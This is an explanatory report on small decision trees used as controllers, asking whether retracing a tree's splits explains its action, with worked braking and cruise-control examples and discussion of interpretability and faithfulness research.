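# Small decision trees as controllers: does retracing the splits explain the decision?

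## How a decision tree controls something

A decision tree is a rule laid out as a series of yes-or-no tests. A person applying it starts with the test at the top, follows each answer to the next test, and stops on reaching a result. Statisticians and computer scientists mostly use decision trees to sort things into classes, such as emails into spam and non-spam. If the results are actions instead of classes, the tree can control a machine or a software agent.

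Engineers like using decision trees as controllers because anyone who has the tree and the measurements can redo the decision by hand. Many researchers also treat the redone decision as an explanation of the action. Whether it explains anything, and what it explains, depends on how trees work and where they come from.

### Controllers, states and runs

A controller is a rule that maps the current state of a system to an action. Different research communities have different words for it, and *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) lists "scheduler", "policy" and "strategy" as synonyms. "Policy" is the usual word in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The state is the set of measurements that the controller receives at one moment, and each measurement is called a feature.

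*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes a basic cycle in which the agent reads the state, chooses an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Repeating this cycle produces a run, the sequence of states and actions. For a car that follows another car, *SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019) divides each step of a run into three parts. The speeds and distance first change for a fixed period according to the laws of motion, then the surroundings may change (the driver in front may brake), and then the controller chooses again.

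The return is the total reward that a controller collects in one run. Researchers usually discount it, so that later rewards count for less. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\text{return} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t),$$

where $R(s_t)$ is the reward in the state at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a car earns 1 for every second in which it stays close to the car ahead without touching it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three good seconds are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The return belongs to the whole run, while a controller of the kind discussed here sees one state at a time and has no memory of how the system got there.

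### Two small trees for braking

A made-up example is useful for the vocabulary. No car runs this controller, and its thresholds come from no engineering standard. The state has two features: the gap *d* to the car ahead, in metres, and the closing speed *c*, in metres per second, which is positive when the gap is shrinking. There are two actions, brake and hold speed. Tree A works like this:

- Is *d* under 10? If yes, brake.
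- If no, is *c* over 5? If yes, brake. If no, hold speed.

Each node in the tree holds a test or an action, and the node at the top is the root. A node with a test is an inner node, and its test is called a split because it divides the states that reach it into two groups. A node with an action is a leaf. Tree A has two inner nodes and three leaves. A state's path is the sequence of test outcomes from the root to the leaf it reaches. A tree's depth is the number of splits on its longest path, which is two for Tree A.

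In the state (15, 6), the gap is 15 metres and closes at 6 metres per second. The gap is not under 10, so the first answer is no. The closing speed is over 5, so the second answer is yes, and the car brakes. For (15, 3), the first answer is again no, but 3 is not over 5, so the car holds its speed. From here on, "retracing" means going back over the tests in this way and giving the path as the explanation of the action.

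Each state reaches exactly one leaf, because at every split it either passes or fails the test, and each outcome leads to a single node below. In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) impose this as an explicit constraint on the optimisation solver that computes their trees. The region of a node is the set of states that reach it, so the regions of the leaves cover all possible states without overlapping. In Tree A, the two braking leaves have the regions "*d* under 10" and "*d* at least 10 and *c* over 5". The leaf for holding speed has the remaining region, "*d* at least 10 and *c* at most 5".

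Tree B has the same thresholds in the opposite order:

- Is *c* over 5? If yes, brake.
- If no, is *d* under 10? If yes, brake. If no, hold speed.

Both trees brake when the gap is under 10 or the closing speed is over 5, and hold speed otherwise, so they choose the same action in every state. Their paths differ, though. For (15, 6), Tree B tests only the closing speed. The trees also divide the braking states differently, since Tree B's first leaf covers every state with *c* over 5, whatever the gap.

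A path covers one step of a run. Suppose the car ahead keeps a constant speed, the controller chooses once a second, and each second of braking reduces the closing speed by 3 metres per second. From (15, 6) the car brakes and reaches (10.5, 3). Both trees hold speed there, then brake again a second later at (7.5, 3). Each of the three actions has a correct and complete path, but none of the paths shows that the car brakes, holds speed and brakes again, which a passenger would probably ask about first.

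Paths can also be short even when the tree is large. A tree of depth *D* can have up to $2^{D+1} - 1$ nodes, so at depth 10 a person retraces at most ten tests in a tree that may have 2,047 nodes. Following one decision is therefore much easier than understanding the whole controller.

Each split in Trees A and B compares one feature with one threshold. Such splits are called axis-aligned because they form lines parallel to the axes on a chart of *d* against *c*. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. For example, the test "*d* − 3*c* is under 0" is true when the gap will be gone in less than three seconds at the present closing speed. The state (15, 6) gives 15 − 18 = −3, so a tree with this one split would brake. For (15, 3) the sum is 6, and the car holds speed. It also holds speed at (60, 6), where Trees A and B brake even though the gap would take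 ten seconds to close. A tree with single-feature splits needs several of them, forming a staircase-shaped boundary, to approximate that slanted line.

Oblique splits can thus make a tree much smaller, but their weights can be hard to interpret. The weights −3 and 1 are easy to interpret because somebody chose them to express a time. Weights that an algorithm finds by search often have no such meaning, and Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021), in *dtControl 2.0*, warn that they can hinder explanation.

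### The claim that retracing explains

In *Supervised Classification*, a textbook-style chapter on classifiers, Loog (2017) lists a possible benefit of trees with single-feature tests. If the tree is not too deep, one can "retrace the steps through the tree" and see which decisions led to the label. This report examines the same claim for controllers, that retracing the splits lets a person see why the controller chose its action.

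Recent work on controllers repeats the idea, often with fewer qualifications. Xiong and colleagues say a person can simulate a tree of limited size, since "one can manually follow the decision path". Saulières describes a family of controllers, including trees, as understandable by their form, meaning that looking at the controller is enough to explain each decision.

Rieder and colleagues hold that the tests along the path explain the result, and their illustration resembles the braking example. Their system blocks unsafe actions, and a first tree sorts states by risk. In the illustration, an agent stands at position 3 and an object at position 7, so they are 4 metres apart. The tree classes this state as critical, meaning that some actions are too risky and others are not, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. A second tree then permits only braking, because the distance is under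 5 metres.

In addition to the two paths, a third display shows a user why keeping the speed is unsafe. The agent would move to position 5, where even braking would lead to a collision within two steps. The test "the distance is under 5 metres" led to the decision, while the predicted collision is the reason for having such a test and comes from a model of how the agent and the object move. Someone who asks why the car braked may want to know either the test or the reason for it, and the claim does not specify which.

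### Where tree controllers come from

There are three ways to make a decision tree that controls something. Engineers can write the tree from a controller that a computer has already worked out, or an algorithm can either train the tree directly on the task or copy it from a neural network.

The first way starts with a model of the system and a requirement, such as "never collide". A solver works out which actions are acceptable in each state and puts them in a table, and a second program compresses the table into a tree. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) did this in *dtControl* for the heating of a ten-room building with heaters in two rooms. The table had 52,488 state-action pairs, and a standard tree-building algorithm needed 8,648 splits to reproduce it. But the table often allowed several actions in the same state. When the program kept one action per state, chosen so that many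 states shared it, the tree needed only three splits.

Retracing that tree takes seconds. The root tests whether the second room is below 20.625 degrees. When the ten rooms run from 20.1 to 21.0 degrees in steps of a tenth, the second room is at 20.2, so the answer is yes, and one more test leads to a leaf that turns both heaters on. The complete tree also shows that the controller uses the temperatures of only two rooms, which would be hard to find in the table. The building can therefore do without the other eight sensors.

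Kinská and colleagues, whose program is a successor to this one, accept slightly worse performance to get a smaller tree. In their example, a robot on a hillside grid has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and one move in ten slides it south. The earlier version of the program needed 33 nodes for the optimal controller. When they allowed the probability of success to fall by at most 0.001, five nodes were enough, and the tree's three paths amount to going up to the top edge, then right, then down. The five-node tree is slightly worse because going up first exposes the robot to repeated slides into an obstacle. Under their definition, if the leaf names an action that is unavailable in the current state, the controller picks an available action at random, so retracing the path does not fully explain the choice.

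In direct training, the algorithm looks for the tree with the highest return, without a finished controller to reproduce, as Xiong and colleagues do. Distillation fits a tree to copy a neural network that already performs the task. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) let trained networks play 1,000 episodes in each of their test environments, recorded every state with the network's action, and fitted a tree to the records. For Atari games, the features in that tree are 16 numbers that a network extracts from the screen images, not quantities like a gap or a speed. Distillation is more common than direct training in the literature up to 2024 that Saulières reviews, with 17 works against 10.

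### A tree for cruise control

Cruise control is the braking example as a real research problem. A car has to keep a safe distance from the car in front and, as a second aim, stay as close to it as safety allows. The state consists of the two speeds and the distance, and the actions are to decelerate, stay in neutral or accelerate. In the version that Ashok and colleagues used in 2021, the computed controller was a table of 300,000 lines that took up 418 megabytes. They describe three trees for it:

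| Tree | Nodes | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tree-building methods | 987 | Everything the table allows |
| One action kept per state | 3 | Slows down until it reaches minimum speed |
| Tests taken from the equations of motion | 11 | Everything the table allows |

The three-node tree is the easiest to retrace because it has only one split. It is safe, since a car that only slows down will not run into the one ahead, but it is useless as cruise control because it does nothing to keep the car close. Its small size came from discarding the permitted actions that would have done so.

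The 11-node tree keeps all of them, and it can do so because of what its splits contain. They are neither single-feature tests nor weighted sums. The researchers began with the standard formula for the distance after *t* seconds,

$$d_{new} = d + (v_f - v_o)\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_f - a_o)\,t^2,$$

where $v_f$ and $v_o$ are the speeds of the front car and of our own, and $a_f$ and $a_o$ their accelerations, each of which can be −2, 0 or 2. They assumed the worst, that the front car brakes all the time. Then they asked what would happen if our car accelerated for one step and braked from then on until both cars were at minimum speed. If the distance stays above the safety limit throughout, accelerating now is safe. That question is the root of the tree. The next split puts the same question about staying in neutral, and the remaining splits mostly deal with cars already at minimum or maximum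 speed.

In the state (15, 6), accelerating fails the test. If our car accelerates for one second while the front car brakes, the gap shrinks to 15 − 6 − 2 = 7 metres and the closing speed rises to 10 metres per second. The cars then touch within another second, even if ours brakes at once. A person who retraces this path learns what would go wrong, because the engineers built the laws of motion into the splits. The path "gap not under 10, closing speed over 5" in Tree A doesn't show this, and neither does a 987-node tree made of ordinary splits for the same controller.

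Reading a small tree has also exposed a mistake. In their 2020 work on the earlier version of the program, Ashok and colleagues obtained a cruise-control tree with very few nodes and noticed that it made the car slow down when the car in front was far away. The tree used only actions that the computed controller allowed, though not all of them. The researchers attributed the odd behaviour to an error in the model of the two cars, which did not match what its designers intended. They could recognise the problem because they already knew how a car should behave on an open road.

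## What makes a decision tree interpretable

People usually call a model interpretable if they can understand it, but researchers use the word for several kinds of understanding. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers claimed interpretability without defining it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the term as ill-defined. The ambiguity matters for tree controllers because a tree can be easy to understand in one sense and nearly impossible to understand in another.

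### Lipton's three senses

Simulatability means that a person can work through every calculation in a reasonable time, given the input and the model's parameters. The strictest version requires that the person can consider the entire model at once. Tree A meets both definitions because it has only two tests.

Because the paths in a larger tree can stay short, Lipton suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed to produce a single output. A larger tree may meet the second standard but not the first. Xiong and colleagues use the second sense when they call a tree of limited size simulatable because a person can follow its path by hand.

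Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a node that stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The splits in Tree A also meet this standard, because anyone can say what "the gap is under 10 metres" means. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered features do not meet it.

Lipton warns that a part of a model can seem meaningful and still mislead. In a model that adds up weighted features to predict flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The meaning of a split similarly depends on the splits above it. In Tree A the test "*c* over 5" applies only to cars with a gap of at least 10 metres, while in Tree B the same test applies to every car.

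Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. For simple linear models, training provably reaches a single best solution. Standard tree-building programs offer no such guarantee. They choose the split that looks best at the root, repeat this further down, and never go back to fix a bad choice. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares two trees for Monk 2, a classic test problem. The standard program built a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.44% of new cases correctly. A newer program, which searches for the best balance of accuracy and size, found a tree with nine leaves that classified 73.15% correctly. Anyone can follow the steps of the standard method, but its user cannot tell how far the result falls short of the best tree of that size.

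### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a model interpretable if it can be explained to people in terms they understand. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given model meets this definition. The paper distinguishes three levels of evaluation.

At the application-grounded level, experts do their real work with the model. For cruise control, researchers could measure whether safety engineers find more faults when they have the tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to use explanations written by people as a baseline.

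Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with non-experts. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the output. With Tree A and the state (15, 6), the right answer is "brake". In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would change it. For the same state, the closing speed would have to fall to 5 or less. In a third task, people choose which of two explanations they find better, which tests their preference rather than whether they can use the explanation.

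In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers try to improve a formal measure, such as the depth of a tree, without running experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have validated the measure or the type of model. A paper that reports only a smaller tree therefore depends on evidence from other studies that smaller trees help readers.

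They also argue that some systems need no explanation. One of their examples is aircraft collision avoidance, which engineers have studied and validated well enough to trust. Explanations become useful when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, for instance because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. The faulty cruise-control model that Ashok and colleagues discovered by reading a tree is an example. Rudin and colleagues are less willing to exempt a vehicle from explanation because it is reliable. Even a very reliable self-driving car can crash when its vision system malfunctions, and someone will then need to know why.

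### Rudin's case for models that explain themselves

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against the common practice of explaining a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates it. A black box is a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret. The simpler model must differ from the black box somewhere, because if it matched completely, nobody would need the black box. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and a user often cannot tell which cases those are.

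An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is its own computation, so no second model is needed to explain it. When a computer runs Tree A on (15, 6), it makes two comparisons, and the path consists of those two comparisons.

In this argument, Rudin uses "explanation" for an account of the model's own workings, not for an account of the world that the model describes. The path in Tree A explains how the controller reached the decision to brake, but not why the situation is dangerous.

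Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys field-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand, so not every decision tree qualifies. Small size is one such constraint. Another is monotonicity, which for a car might mean that a longer gap never leads to harder braking. A third is agreement with the laws of physics, as in the 11-node cruise-control tree whose tests came from the equations of motion.

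For trees that sort things into classes, Rudin writes the search for a small and accurate one as

$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f \text{ is wrong on example } i] \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f),$$

where *f* is the tree, *n* the number of examples and size the number of leaves. The first part is the share of mistakes, and λ is the price of a leaf. At λ = 0.01, one more leaf has to remove at least one percentage point of error to be worth having. This formula controls size only. Whether the features mean anything is up to the people who prepared the data.

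Rudin rejects the common assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate. A finite dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and some of these are probably simple. Readable models also help people correct their data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, switching algorithms on a fixed dataset changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

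Rudin's evidence comes from prediction, mostly with meaningful features. A controller's mistakes also change which states it reaches next, so good results in prediction may not carry over to control. The later survey by Rudin and colleagues distinguishes interpretability from sparsity, or small size. They accept that making a model smaller nearly always reduces its accuracy somewhat, especially when it is already very small.

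### Measures of size

Since experiments with people are expensive, most papers on tree controllers measure tree size instead. In a tree of yes-or-no tests, the number of leaves is one more than the number of splits, so it hardly matters which of the two a paper reports. Depth measures only the longest path. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* makes its ordinary trees simulatable by limiting depth, and *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) also limits the total number of features.

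Average path length is closer to what a person does when retracing decisions day after day. If a share $p_\ell$ of the states reaches leaf $\ell$, and that leaf lies $d_\ell$ tests below the root, the average is

$$L = \sum_{\ell} p_\ell \, d_\ell.$$

Suppose a car records 100 states on a drive, of which 10 have a gap under 10 metres and 20 have a closing speed over 5. Tree A, which tests the gap first, uses one test for 10 states and two for the other 90, an average of 1.9 tests per state. Tree B, which tests the closing speed first, uses one test for 20 states and two for the other 80, an average of 1.8. The averages differ even though the trees have the same depth, number of leaves and actions. In heavy traffic with many short gaps, Tree A could have the lower average.

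Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, count leaves because the number does not depend on how someone writes the program. But a neural network has no leaves or paths, so we cannot compare it with a tree by counting them.

### Scoring controllers without human subjects

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compare the two by turning every controller into a plain computer program, which they call unfolding. A controller that multiplies features by weights normally runs as one line of code that calls a library. The unfolded version lists each multiplication, addition and comparison in order. For Mountain Car, a standard task with two features and three actions, the unfolded linear controller calculates three weighted sums and picks the action with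 the largest sum.

Kohler and colleagues then measure how long the program takes to choose an action and how many bytes it occupies. The two measures correspond to Lipton's subtypes of simulatability. Running time stands for the effort of working out one action, and program size for the effort of reading the whole controller. They criticise earlier work for relying on node counts alone, since a person working out one action doesn't visit every node.

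Unfolding was necessary because without it, controllers of the same type scored almost the same even when their parameter counts differed greatly. After unfolding, trees did better than neural networks on running time, but networks could do better on program size when parameter counts were similar.

Kohler and colleagues regard these results as support for their method. The running times are consistent with earlier experiments in which readers found trees easier than models made of equations. The program sizes are consistent with Lipton's view that a compact network may be easier to understand than a deep tree, but Lipton argued for this view without testing it experimentally. The evidence for program size as a measure of human effort is therefore weaker than the evidence for running time.

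Both measures also miss things that matter to a reader. A computer multiplies 0.969 by 14.2 about as easily as it checks whether 14.2 is under 10, but most people would need paper for the multiplication. Replacing the label "s[0]" with "gap_to_car_ahead" would make a program easier to read, but it would also make the file larger and its score worse.

### Whether interpretability costs return

Kohler and colleagues used these measures to check whether simpler controllers earn less reward. They fitted simpler controllers to copy trained neural networks from a public collection. The simpler controllers were of 15 types: linear controllers, five sizes each of ordinary and oblique trees, and four sizes of small network. Repeated fitting produced about 40,000 controllers for 16 tasks, but only about 400 of them were for the four Atari games.

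How much performance a controller lost when it was simplified depended on the task. In LunarLander, where the controller lands a spacecraft, controllers could become simpler up to a point without losing return. The best compromise between simplicity and return was a small network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong. In Seaquest, a game with 180 features, none of the simplified controllers reached the score that counted as solving the game. The number of features was the best predictor of how simple a good controller could be, with a weight of 81% in the model of running time and 36% in the model of program size.

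For Pong, the paper claims that solving the game requires a minimum level of interpretability. This can hold only among the simplified controllers, because the original neural network also solved Pong. The researchers set the passing score no higher than the network's own score.

In this experiment, Rudin's claim that interpretability need not reduce performance holds for some control tasks but not for Seaquest at the controller sizes tested. All the controllers were copies of networks, so the experiment does not show how well a tree of the same size could do if it learned the task directly.

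### Four difficult trees

A tree with 1,000 leaves can have paths of only ten tests. If each test takes five seconds, a person can work out an action in 50 seconds, but needs 83 minutes to read all 999 splits once and could not remember them all. A neural network with two features, two layers of four units and two outputs has only 42 parameters, and a person with a calculator could go through all of it sooner. So the large tree is simulatable for one action but not as a whole. Rudin accepts this, noting that a large logical model can still give a small explanation for each case. However, the decision may not have needed all ten tests.

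Small size doesn't help if nobody can name the features. The Atari trees of Qian and colleagues test 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. A tree like this with three splits might have a path that reads "feature 7 is under 0.31, feature 12 is over 1.4, so move left". Anyone who has the numbers can follow that path, and the tree scores very well on every measure of size. But a player looking at the screen can't tell whether feature 7 is under 0.31, or what change on the screen would alter that. The full calculation from screen to action also includes the network, which hardly anyone could calculate by hand.

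*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats Lipton's senses as levels, a popular ordering in which any simulatable model is also decomposable. On that definition the three-split tree isn't simulatable, because its parts have no meaning, even though its arithmetic is easy enough for a child to follow. Keeping the senses separate describes the tree better, since it can then be simulatable without being decomposable.

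How easy an oblique tree is to interpret depends on its weights. A reader of the split "*d* − 3*c* is under 0" can work out that a car in the state (15, 6) would hold its speed if the gap were three metres longer. With eight features and weights such as 0.83 and −2.61, a reader can still do the same calculation, but few could say what the sum represents. Kohler and colleagues make a similar objection to a proof that there are small oblique trees that solve mazes optimally. They ask how anyone knows that people can interpret those trees.

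Some trees have a formula in each leaf instead of a fixed action. Suppose a car brakes at 2 + 0.5*c* metres per second squared if the gap is under 10 metres, and at 0.3*c* otherwise. For a gap of 15 metres and *c* = 6, the path has a single test, which only determines which formula to use, and that formula gives 1.8. With more features, most of the controller is in the leaves. Kohler and colleagues' HalfCheetah task, a simulated running robot, has 17 features and six numbers to set at every step, so a leaf with a full linear formula for each would hold 108 numbers, and counting leaves would miss nearly all of them.

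*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey to measure how well people understand formulas. Some questions asked for a formula's output, which tests simulatability. Others asked how the formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval, which tests decomposability. Questions about behaviour are harder to answer for a tree of formulas. At a closing speed of 4, the car in the example brakes at 4 metres per second squared when the gap is just under 10 metres, and at 1.2 when it is 10 or more. To see this jump, a reader has to combine both formulas with the split above them.

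### When a larger tree is easier to read

A larger tree may seem more readable than a smaller one if its attributes are clear. Alex Freitas, who reviewed interpretable classifiers in 2014, made this point, and Ringer and Tokic raise it against their own leaf count. Rudin and colleagues cite Freitas and an earlier paper by Tapio Elomaa for the related observation that people resist very simple explanations of complicated matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise expect that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

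The cruise-control trees support this view. An engineer would recognise the collision tests in the 11-node tree but would learn little about keeping a safe distance from reading the three-node tree. Readers cope better with larger explanations when the pieces are familiar. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose studying what those pieces are, how many an explanation contains and how they fit together. Ringer and Tokic, who shrink trees by cutting branches, say user studies are still needed to show which measures match human understanding.

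### What different claims require

Claims about tree controllers need different kinds of interpretability, as the table shows.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The path explains how the controller chose this action | A person can work through one path, and its features have a meaning |
| The tree shows the controller's general strategy | A person can take in the whole tree, and its splits have a meaning |
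| A smaller copy is more interpretable | Experiments with readers support the measure of size |
| No tree of this size does better | The training method comes with a proof |
| The controller is safe in every state covered | A solver can check the tree, whether or not a person can read it |

Meaningful features matter even for the claim about safety. A solver can process "feature 7" as easily as "the gap to the car ahead", but someone has to write down the property the solver should prove. An engineer can require the car to brake whenever the gap is under 10 metres, but can't state that requirement in terms of feature 7 without knowing how feature 7 relates to the gap.

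## Readable explanations and faithful explanations

An explanation can be easy to follow and convincing even when it is wrong. Suppose a neural network controls a car and brakes because it has detected brake lights ahead, while the dashboard displays "the gap is under 10 metres". The driver can see that the gap is short, so the message makes sense, but the network did not use the gap in its decision.

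In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. They write about programs that process text, but the definitions apply to any model. From here on, "readable" means easy to follow and convincing, whether or not the explanation is true. "Faithful" means true of the thing the explanation claims to explain, so calling an explanation faithful always requires naming that thing.

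### Each property without the other

The dashboard message is readable but not faithful to the network. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a program that learns to write explanations from ones written by people. It learns what people accept as a reason, but nothing guarantees that its text matches what the model did. They worry that a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might mistake a convincing explanation for the model's real reasoning.

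An explanation can also be faithful without being readable. A complete list of the multiplications in a neural network is faithful to the network, but nobody could follow it. The paths in Qian and colleagues' Atari trees are also faithful but not readable, because their features are unnamed.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful. For example, a system could highlight random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decides.

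They also warn against trusting a model's explanations just because its designers call it inherently interpretable, which challenges Rudin's argument for such models. For a tree, the claim is fairly easy to check, because an engineer can compare the program that runs in the car with the tree on the display.

### Faithful to what?

Someone who asks why the car braked may want to know about any of five things:

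- The steps that this tree computed: which tests did the program run, and how did they come out?
- The input-output rule: in which states does the car brake, whatever tests the program uses to find out?
- The teacher, if the tree is a copy of another controller: why did the neural network brake?
- The reason training produced the rule: why is the threshold 10 metres and not 12?
- The consequences of the action: what happens if the car brakes, and what would happen if it didn't?

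The argument for retracing the splits is that the path explains the action because the controller executed that path, and executing it caused the action.

An ordinary decision tree that is itself in control does execute the path that a reader retraces, but some trees have no single path. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) train trees whose splits give each side a weight instead of choosing one, so all the leaves contribute to the choice of action. After training, they convert the result into an ordinary tree that people can inspect. Retracing the ordinary tree is faithful to the controller's steps only if that tree also replaces the original as the controller.

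The claim about causes depends on what "caused" means. In the state (8, 6), Tree A brakes because the gap is under 10 metres. This test was a step in the process that led to braking, but it made no difference to the action. With a gap of 15 metres, the car would still have braked at the next split, because the closing speed was over 5.

If "caused" means "was a step in the process", the argument succeeds, and the path explains how this tree arrived at the action. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that strictly faithful explanations exist, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. The path of an ordinary tree is an exception, since it includes every test the program ran for this state. The argument needs further premises for the other four things on the list.

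### Trees A and B in the same state

Tree B also brakes at (8, 6), but it does so because the closing speed is over 5, without testing the gap. Cars with Tree A and Tree B would act alike in every state, yet a driver who retraces this decision would get "the gap is under 10" from Tree A and "the closing speed is over 5" from Tree B.

*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) gives a method for proving that two trees implement the same rule. The method pairs each leaf of one tree with every leaf of the other that has a different action, and checks whether any state could reach both. Trees A and B have four such pairs. For example, no state reaches both Tree A's leaf for gaps under 10 and Tree B's leaf for holding speed, which requires a gap of at least 10. No state reaches both leaves in any of the other three pairs either, so the trees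 are equivalent. Comparing two trees with 1,203 nodes each took 3.7 seconds on a laptop.

Equivalent trees are common among small classifiers. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) collected all the trees of depth three or less that scored close to the best on a dataset about rearrest after prison. After they left out trees in which a final split led to the same result on both sides, about 3,900 trees remained on average, representing only about 2,100 different rules. For a dataset about shopping coupons, 136 trees represented 55 rules. The share of equivalent trees could be different for controllers.

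This makes retracing unfaithful by one standard that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, which rules out any method that gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. Retracing also does badly on a related test, which requires similar explanations for similar inputs with the same output. In Tree A, the car brakes at (9.9, 6) because the gap is under 10. At (10.1, 6), where the gap is only 20 centimetres longer, it brakes because the gap is not under 10 and the closing speed is over 5.

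A defender of retracing can reply that each path is still true of its own tree. The standard assumes that two models make the same decisions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg present this as an assumption behind existing tests and don't judge whether it holds. If reasoning means the steps computed, Trees A and B are a counterexample. The difference in steps can matter in practice. If the gap sensor fails at (8, 6), Tree A can't get past its root, while Tree B still brakes. McTavish and colleagues similarly describe a tree as a classifier together with a particular way of evaluating it.

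The reply is correct, but it implies that the path describes how the tree evaluates the rule, not the rule itself. A true path can therefore mislead people about how the car behaves. A driver whose car uses Tree A may learn that it braked because the gap was under 10 and conclude that it would have held its speed with a longer gap, which is false at (15, 6).

### Explanations of the rule

Some explanations depend only on the rule. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, defines two of them. Let $f$ be the controller's rule, $v$ the current state and $S$ a set of features. The values of the features in $S$ are enough to fix the action if

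$$\text{for every state } x:\quad x_S = v_S \ \Rightarrow\ f(x) = f(v).$$

In words, every state with the same values for the features in $S$ leads to the same action, whatever its other features are. If no feature can be removed from $S$ without losing this guarantee, $S$ is a sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the action if their values changed.

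At (8, 6), either the gap or the closing speed alone is a sufficient reason for braking. The only contrastive explanation contains both features, because the car would hold its speed only if the gap were longer and the closing speed lower. Neither tree's path shows that both would have to change.

The formula refers to the rule $f$ but not to any tree. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that two classifiers implement the same rule exactly when they have the same sufficient reasons, so Trees A and B, which both implement $f$, have the same sufficient reasons in every state. But sufficient reasons are not faithful to the steps a tree takes. At (8, 6), the closing speed is a sufficient reason even in a car with Tree A, which never tests it there.

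McTavish and colleagues turn the whole tree into a short logical formula in which the tests have no order. For Trees A and B, the formula is the rule that they share. Such a formula can still give an answer when some measurements are missing, as long as the others determine it. When the researchers randomly deleted half of the measurements in four datasets, this method could classify between 2.4 and 3.9 times as many cases as following the path from the root. However, finding the shortest formula can take a very long time. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev stopped the program after 150,000 seconds on a specially constructed tree with only 45 nodes.

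In the state (8, 6), each path happens to match one of the sufficient reasons. Longer paths often contain tests that are unnecessary for the decision, and a path with such tests is not a sufficient reason.

### The teacher, the training and the consequences

A path through the tree explains the teacher's decision only if the teacher depended on the same features in the same way. Matching actions don't establish this. Trees A and B choose the same action in every state but use different tests, so a tree could match a neural network perfectly and still misrepresent how the network reaches its decisions. Rudin pointed out that where the tree and the network disagree, the tree's explanation is wrong.

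The path also doesn't show how the tree came about. An engineer might have put the gap first because short gaps cause most accidents, or a training program might have put it there by chance. McTavish and colleagues trained three trees on the same artificial data and changed only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The trees implemented the same rule, but a common score of feature importance, which depends on where each feature is in the tree, varied widely between them. A feature may therefore be at the root because of a random choice rather than because it is the most important one for the task.

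To explain the consequences, a person needs a model of how the cars move. If the car ahead keeps a constant speed and ours brakes at $a$ metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by another $c^2/(2a)$ metres. On a dry road with $a = 3$, a car at (8, 6) needs 6 metres and ends up 2 metres behind the other car. On a wet road with $a = 2$, it needs 9 metres and hits the car ahead. Tree A follows the same path, "the gap is under 10", in both cases.

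### "Braked because it was dangerous"

People rarely explain an action by listing tests. A driver who asks why the car braked would probably prefer "because it was dangerous" to "because *d* was under 10". The first answer is readable, but Tree A doesn't test for danger or estimate harm. It would also brake at (8, −4), where the gap to the car ahead is growing by 4 metres per second.

Most listeners would take the sentence to mean that the controller assessed the situation and acted to avoid harm. The sentence could still be faithful to the steps if everyone understands "dangerous" as short for "the gap is under 10". It may also be faithful to the reason for the rule, if an engineer chose the threshold to prevent collisions.

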